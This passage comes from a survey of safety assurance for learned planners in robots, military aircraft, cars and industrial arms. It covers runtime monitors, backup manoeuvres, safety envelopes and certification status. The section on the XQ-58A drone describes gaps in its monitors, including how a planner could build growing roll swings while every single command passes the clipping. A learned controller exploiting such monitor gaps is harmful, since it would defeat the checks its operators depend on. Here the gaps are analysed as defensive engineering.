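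Grounding can also fail when the detector is correct. LIMP interprets "left of" as seen from the origin of its map. Someone facing the other way would describe the same object as "right of", so the robot would fetch the wrong one.

The robot's own actions also make the map outdated. In one of Quartey's simulated examples, the robot takes a ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. The next instruction concerns the same ball, and a robot still using the original map would look under the table. Quartey's REALM updates the map after each planned action, but the update is a prediction. If the ball rolls away after the robot puts it down, the map will be wrong until a camera detects the ball again.

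Tools such as RoVer-CoRe can account for a position error of known size, but a bound on position error doesn't help when an object is missing from the map. A missing object also may not cause a failure right away. Kim and colleagues describe how an early grounding error can stay hidden for several steps and cause a failure only when the robot later touches something.

### Actions that fail

The gap between the rates of correct plans and completed tasks measures the third link. In 2022, researchers at Google tested SayCan, in which a language model chooses among trained skills, on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so the gap grew from 10 to 21 percentage points while the rate of correct plans fell by only 3.

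The obvious remedy is for the robot to treat "turn the knob" as an attempt that may fail, and to check that the burner is off before lifting the pan. This works well where there is a simple sensor, such as a thermometer or a power meter. Otherwise the robot has to judge from camera images, perhaps with a detector like the best one in the survey by Li and colleagues, which had a balanced accuracy of 77%.

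Suppose such a detector correctly classifies 77% of both failed and successful grasps, and 100 of 1,000 grasps fail. It misses 23 of the failures and raises 207 false alarms, so almost three quarters of its alarms are false. It still reduces the failure rate among the grasps it approves from 10% to about 3%, but a robot that stops for every alarm would also stop for 207 grasps that would have succeeded.

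In PACTS, also by Quartey, a network generates a robot's movement and predicts which conditions will hold afterwards, such as "the robot is holding the pan". A planner can use these predictions to notice a lack of progress, but they can't confirm that the robot has grasped the pan.

Recording what each action did makes repair easier. ASPIRE, a system covered by Li and colleagues, stores the images before and after every perception and control call. A coding agent can then see, for example, that the gripper closed beside a pot's handle because the program had aimed at the centre of the pot. These records and a library of stored skills together raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. The agent could rerun each repaired program many times, which is easy in simulation but not on a real robot handling something hazardous, such as a hot pan.

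### Errors a checker can detect

| Error | Can the checker detect it? |
|---|---|
| Malformed formula or unknown symbol | Yes, before planning |
| Requirements that contradict each other | Yes, because no plan can satisfy them |
| Well-formed formula with the wrong meaning | No |
| Missing rule | No |
| Wrong label or missing object | Only if a later measurement contradicts the map |
| Action that the model doesn't allow in the present state | Yes, before execution |
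| Action without its modelled effect | Only afterwards, and only if the robot measures the effect |

The formula with the misplaced bracket belongs in the second row if the robot starts away from the monument, since it can't already be there. The pan formula that omits the order belongs in the third row, and the checker uses it without flagging the error.

Such errors can also affect test results. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter had a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Those failures may have been due to the test rather than the robot.

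### Fixed rules or rules that depend on context?

One response to these errors is to use only a few fixed rules, such as a speed limit and a geofence (a boundary the robot must not cross). These rules require only the robot's position and speed, not a language model or object recognition. An engineer writes them once and can test them thoroughly. They also prevent a lot of harm. For example, slowing the braking robot from 0.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 0.35 m to about 0.11 m, whatever is in front of it.

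Limiting a robot's speed does not make it safe for the robot to hand a knife to a toddler or put a metal bowl in a microwave. Kim and colleagues distinguish physical safety from semantic safety, which concerns hazards such as dangerous instructions and misunderstood goals. Rules against these hazards have to refer to people, objects and circumstances. Fixed rules can also be wrong in a particular case. For example, a geofence around the bathroom usually protects privacy, but it also keeps the robot away from someone who has fallen there.

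Contextual rules bring back all three links. RoboGuard's failures, for example, came from missing or wrong formulas. The choice therefore depends on whether the robot can reliably measure what makes a situation dangerous. Position and speed may be enough in a fenced warehouse aisle, but they are not enough in a home, where many hazards depend on what an object is and who is nearby.

The two kinds of rule work best in layers. If contextual rules can only add restrictions, the fixed limits still apply when a contextual rule is mistranslated or missing, so the robot still drives slowly and stays out of forbidden areas. The drawback is that a contextual rule then can't lift a fixed one, as the bathroom case requires. An engineer who allows such exceptions should keep them few and have a person confirm each one, since a single wrong label could otherwise switch off protection that didn't depend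 on labels.

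## Use in aircraft, road vehicles and industrial robots

Nobody has formally verified a large learned planner in regular use, whether a language model or a vision-language-action model. The methods used outside the laboratory are mostly runtime checks on quantities a machine can measure directly, such as position, speed and distance. One such check, used on aircraft flown by human pilots, has a clear record of saving lives.

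### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. This resembles fail-safe planning with a single stored manoeuvre and the pilot in place of the untrusted planner.

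The U.S. Air Force requires the system to act only when a collision would otherwise follow, so it waits until the last moment. Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

By about 2019, when more than 600 F-16s carried Auto GCAS, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The count is probably higher now. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before he came round. This is strong evidence that the override works, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up.

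The record is less informative about how often the system fails. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Checking that figure would also require the number of crashes that happened despite the system. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it could, for example, fail to prevent a crash if the terrain data were wrong.

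The override's record also applies only partly to learned planners, because human pilots rarely fly at the ground and so seldom trigger it. A badly trained planner might trigger it on every flight, and a rare flaw in the override would then matter much more.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controllers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, learned planners first flew it in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. They fought simulated opponents at long range and in close dogfights. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours of flying time.

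In September 2023, learned planners flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other.

The Air Current describes a protection system from the late 1990s, older than the planners, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The system applies the Simplex idea in hardware that engineers had trusted for two decades and left unchanged. The safety pilot can also switch the planner off at any time.

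Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to do so during the dogfights. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme's manager says the same of the flights leading up to them.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Air Force's announcements don't include the number of automatic safety trips, which can end a test without any decision by the pilot. The number of flights is also small. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. This bound assumes the planner was the same on every flight, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines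 of flight-critical software during testing.

The team trained and tested the planners used in these flights for compliance with safety rules, such as staying within the flight envelope and avoiding collisions, but did not prove that they would comply. The Defense Department, in a summary quoted by DefenseScoop, described the work as "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". A participant quoted by DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the live flights differed in some ways from the simulations, though without major problems.

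Later tests added harder tasks and more monitoring. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of missile evasion and of programs that assess whether a planner flies as it did in simulation. In April 2026, learned planners used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A parallel programme tested rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

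### Gaps in the checks on an uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so it depends more on automatic checks. In July 2023, planners trained by reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a large military drone. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, examined the drone's protections before the flight. They used STPA, a method for finding how each command could become dangerous, and assumed that the planner could do anything at any time.

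The drone's computer clipped the planner's commands to fixed ranges and disconnected the planner if the aircraft went beyond its speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot could also disconnect it. Bowers and Thomas found three gaps:

- The computer clipped each command separately, so it did not block dangerous combinations. It also kept no record of earlier commands. A planner could therefore roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings while every single command stayed within its range.
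- The speed and altitude limits were hard to change. The team could not test the automatic switch-off at a harmless altitude first, only by flying into the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the planner was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the planner was not in control.

The design was already fixed, so the team could only make up for such gaps with extra test procedures. A reachability check of the whole manoeuvre would catch the first gap. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) partly addresses the second. Its plan for a hypothetical formation flight includes separate tests in which a script, not the neural network, sends commands to the safety filter.

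### A safety filter with a theorem

The X-62A has also carried a filter with a formal guarantee, though with a human pilot at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

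The program finds $h$ by simulating the backup turn from the present state and taking the smallest safety margin along the way, including a condition that the turn ends safely. If $\beta$ is 0.01 per foot and the lowest point of the turn would be 300 ft above the lowest permitted altitude, the backup has a weight of 5%. At 100 ft the weight is 37%, and at zero the backup has full control.

Under the theorem, an aircraft that starts with $h \ge 0$ keeps $h \ge 0$ whatever the pilot does, because the backup turn alone would keep it safe from any such state and takes over completely at the boundary. The filter is fast enough for a model with eight state variables because it needs no gradient of $h$.

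In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights. Pilots tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a geofence and pull more than 4 g. The altitude limits and the geofence held, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

The fault lay in the aircraft model, not the theorem. The model treats the aircraft's response to a load command as a simple lag, which approaches the commanded value without passing it. The real response is more complicated and overshot the commanded value. Singletary and colleagues propose adding a margin to the limit or using a more detailed model. The aircraft also moved mildly up and down when a pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, because control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

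### Encounters that test flights miss

A proof can cover situations that flight tests miss, although a flight can expose a wrong model. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace and his colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing neural network for collision avoidance (Cofer, 2023). They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction and is less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at exactly the minimum distance considered in the analysis, an encounter that a test pilot might never fly. Like the ACAS Xu properties, these results concern the network's decisions and not a complete flight.

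Cofer's group at Collins Aerospace supplements such analysis by putting monitors around the neural network and applying formal methods to the monitors and the switching logic. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that the group chose this design because certification normally traces each piece of source code to a requirement, which is impossible for a neural network's code.

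*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft. Cofer reports that the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with the same kind of run-time assurance.

Field records could in principle replace such arguments, but only after an enormous amount of flying. Civil aviation usually requires a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence from experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to accumulate those hours. Field records do have the advantage of including causes of failure that nobody thought to model.

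### Safe distances on the road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known formal safety envelope for cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. For a car that follows another, it requires a distance of at least

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

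or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still accelerate at $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most.

The formula is a reachability calculation for two braking cars, solved in advance. If both drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the required distance is 40 m. If the engineer assumes that the front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, it falls to 32 m. The shorter distance disrupts dense traffic less but gives no guarantee if the front car can brake harder than assumed. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions of this kind that a safety model must include but does not set their values.

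Mobileye builds RSS into the driving policy of production systems it sells to carmakers. The effect of RSS on crashes is hard to establish because the crash reports that US regulators have collected for automated vehicles since 2021 do not record whether a safety envelope had changed the planner's command. A low crash rate could also come from good perception, a cautious planner or easy roads. The online reachability checks of Pek and colleagues are more general, but public documents do not show them in production cars.

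A similar formula has legal force. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and brake by themselves in their lane. If another car cuts in at a lower, constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The first term is the time needed when the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. For a car at 60 km/h and an intruder at 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 s, or a gap of 4.5 m. German authorities approved the first such system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. Approval involves tests and audits of the whole car. It does not require a proof about any neural network inside.

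### Speed-and-separation monitoring for industrial arms

Factories use an even simpler reachability check. Under speed-and-separation monitoring, a robot arm must stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + s_r + c.$$

The person walks toward the arm at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $t_r$ and the arm's braking time $t_s$. The arm moves at speed $v_r$ during the reaction time and covers a distance $s_r$ while braking. The margin $c$ allows for errors in the positions of the person and the arm, and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before being detected.

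Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, braking takes 0.3 s over 0.15 m, and $c$ is 0.20 m. If nothing measures the person's speed, the usual assumption is 1.6 m/s. The distance is then 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s with the same deceleration, the distance falls to 0.51 m. An arm can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer still.

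The check doesn't depend on the planner that moves the arm, provided a separate safety controller monitors the arm's speed and can stop it. It also needs no grounding, because a safety laser scanner measures distances and treats anything that enters its field as a person. The arm may therefore stop for a box, but the system cannot mistake a worker for one. Engineers commonly use equipment rated at performance level d, which means it fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average.

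The check still relies on assumptions about the physical world. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in those 0.4 s instead of the assumed 0.64 m, and could reach the arm before it stops. The check covers only contact between a person and the arm, so people need other protection from objects that the arm throws or drops.

### What current rules accept as evidence

Aviation has the most detailed rules for learned components, but most are still drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that a component performs its function safely within a declared operating domain. This evidence includes representative training data, robustness tests, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring after deployment. EASA sorts applications by the human's role, from Level 0, where the AI only processes information, to Level 3, where it may act with little or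 no human intervention in real time.

A planner that flies alone would be at Level 3, where the guidance is least settled. EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. Reinforcement learning and Level 3 appear only in a concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August.

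Formal methods can supply part of this evidence. A joint project by EASA and Collins Aerospace applied them to a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, and found them usable for several certification objectives. The network supports maintenance on the ground and does not control any aircraft function in flight.

The joint standard from the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is also late. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a separate report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

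ASTM F3269 describes how to use a monitor and a trusted backup to bound the behaviour of a function too complex to certify by ordinary means. The evidence for certification then concerns the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. Cofer's taxiing demonstration followed the 2017 edition, and a 2021 revision extended the standard from uncrewed aircraft to aircraft in general.

Neural network controllers are also difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), which applies the monitor-and-backup approach to them. The head of the Test Pilot School says in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that no pathway existed to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

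| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first AI rules | proposed, not final | data quality, testing, robustness, monitoring |
| EASA's guidance on Level 3 | proposed, comments closed | the same themes, extended to reinforcement learning |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft | development and assurance process |
| ASTM F3269 | published | a monitor and backup that bound its behaviour |
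| ISO 10218 | revised in 2025 | reliable safety functions around the robot |
| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | outside assessment if it performs a safety function |

For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the earlier specification for robots that share space with people, including speed-and-separation monitoring. The standard sets requirements for the safety functions, so a manufacturer can use a learned planner without proving anything about it, as long as those functions do not depend on the planner.

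Different rules apply when the learned component itself performs the safety function, such as a camera network that detects people and stops the arm. The EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The regulation doesn't require formal verification in either case.
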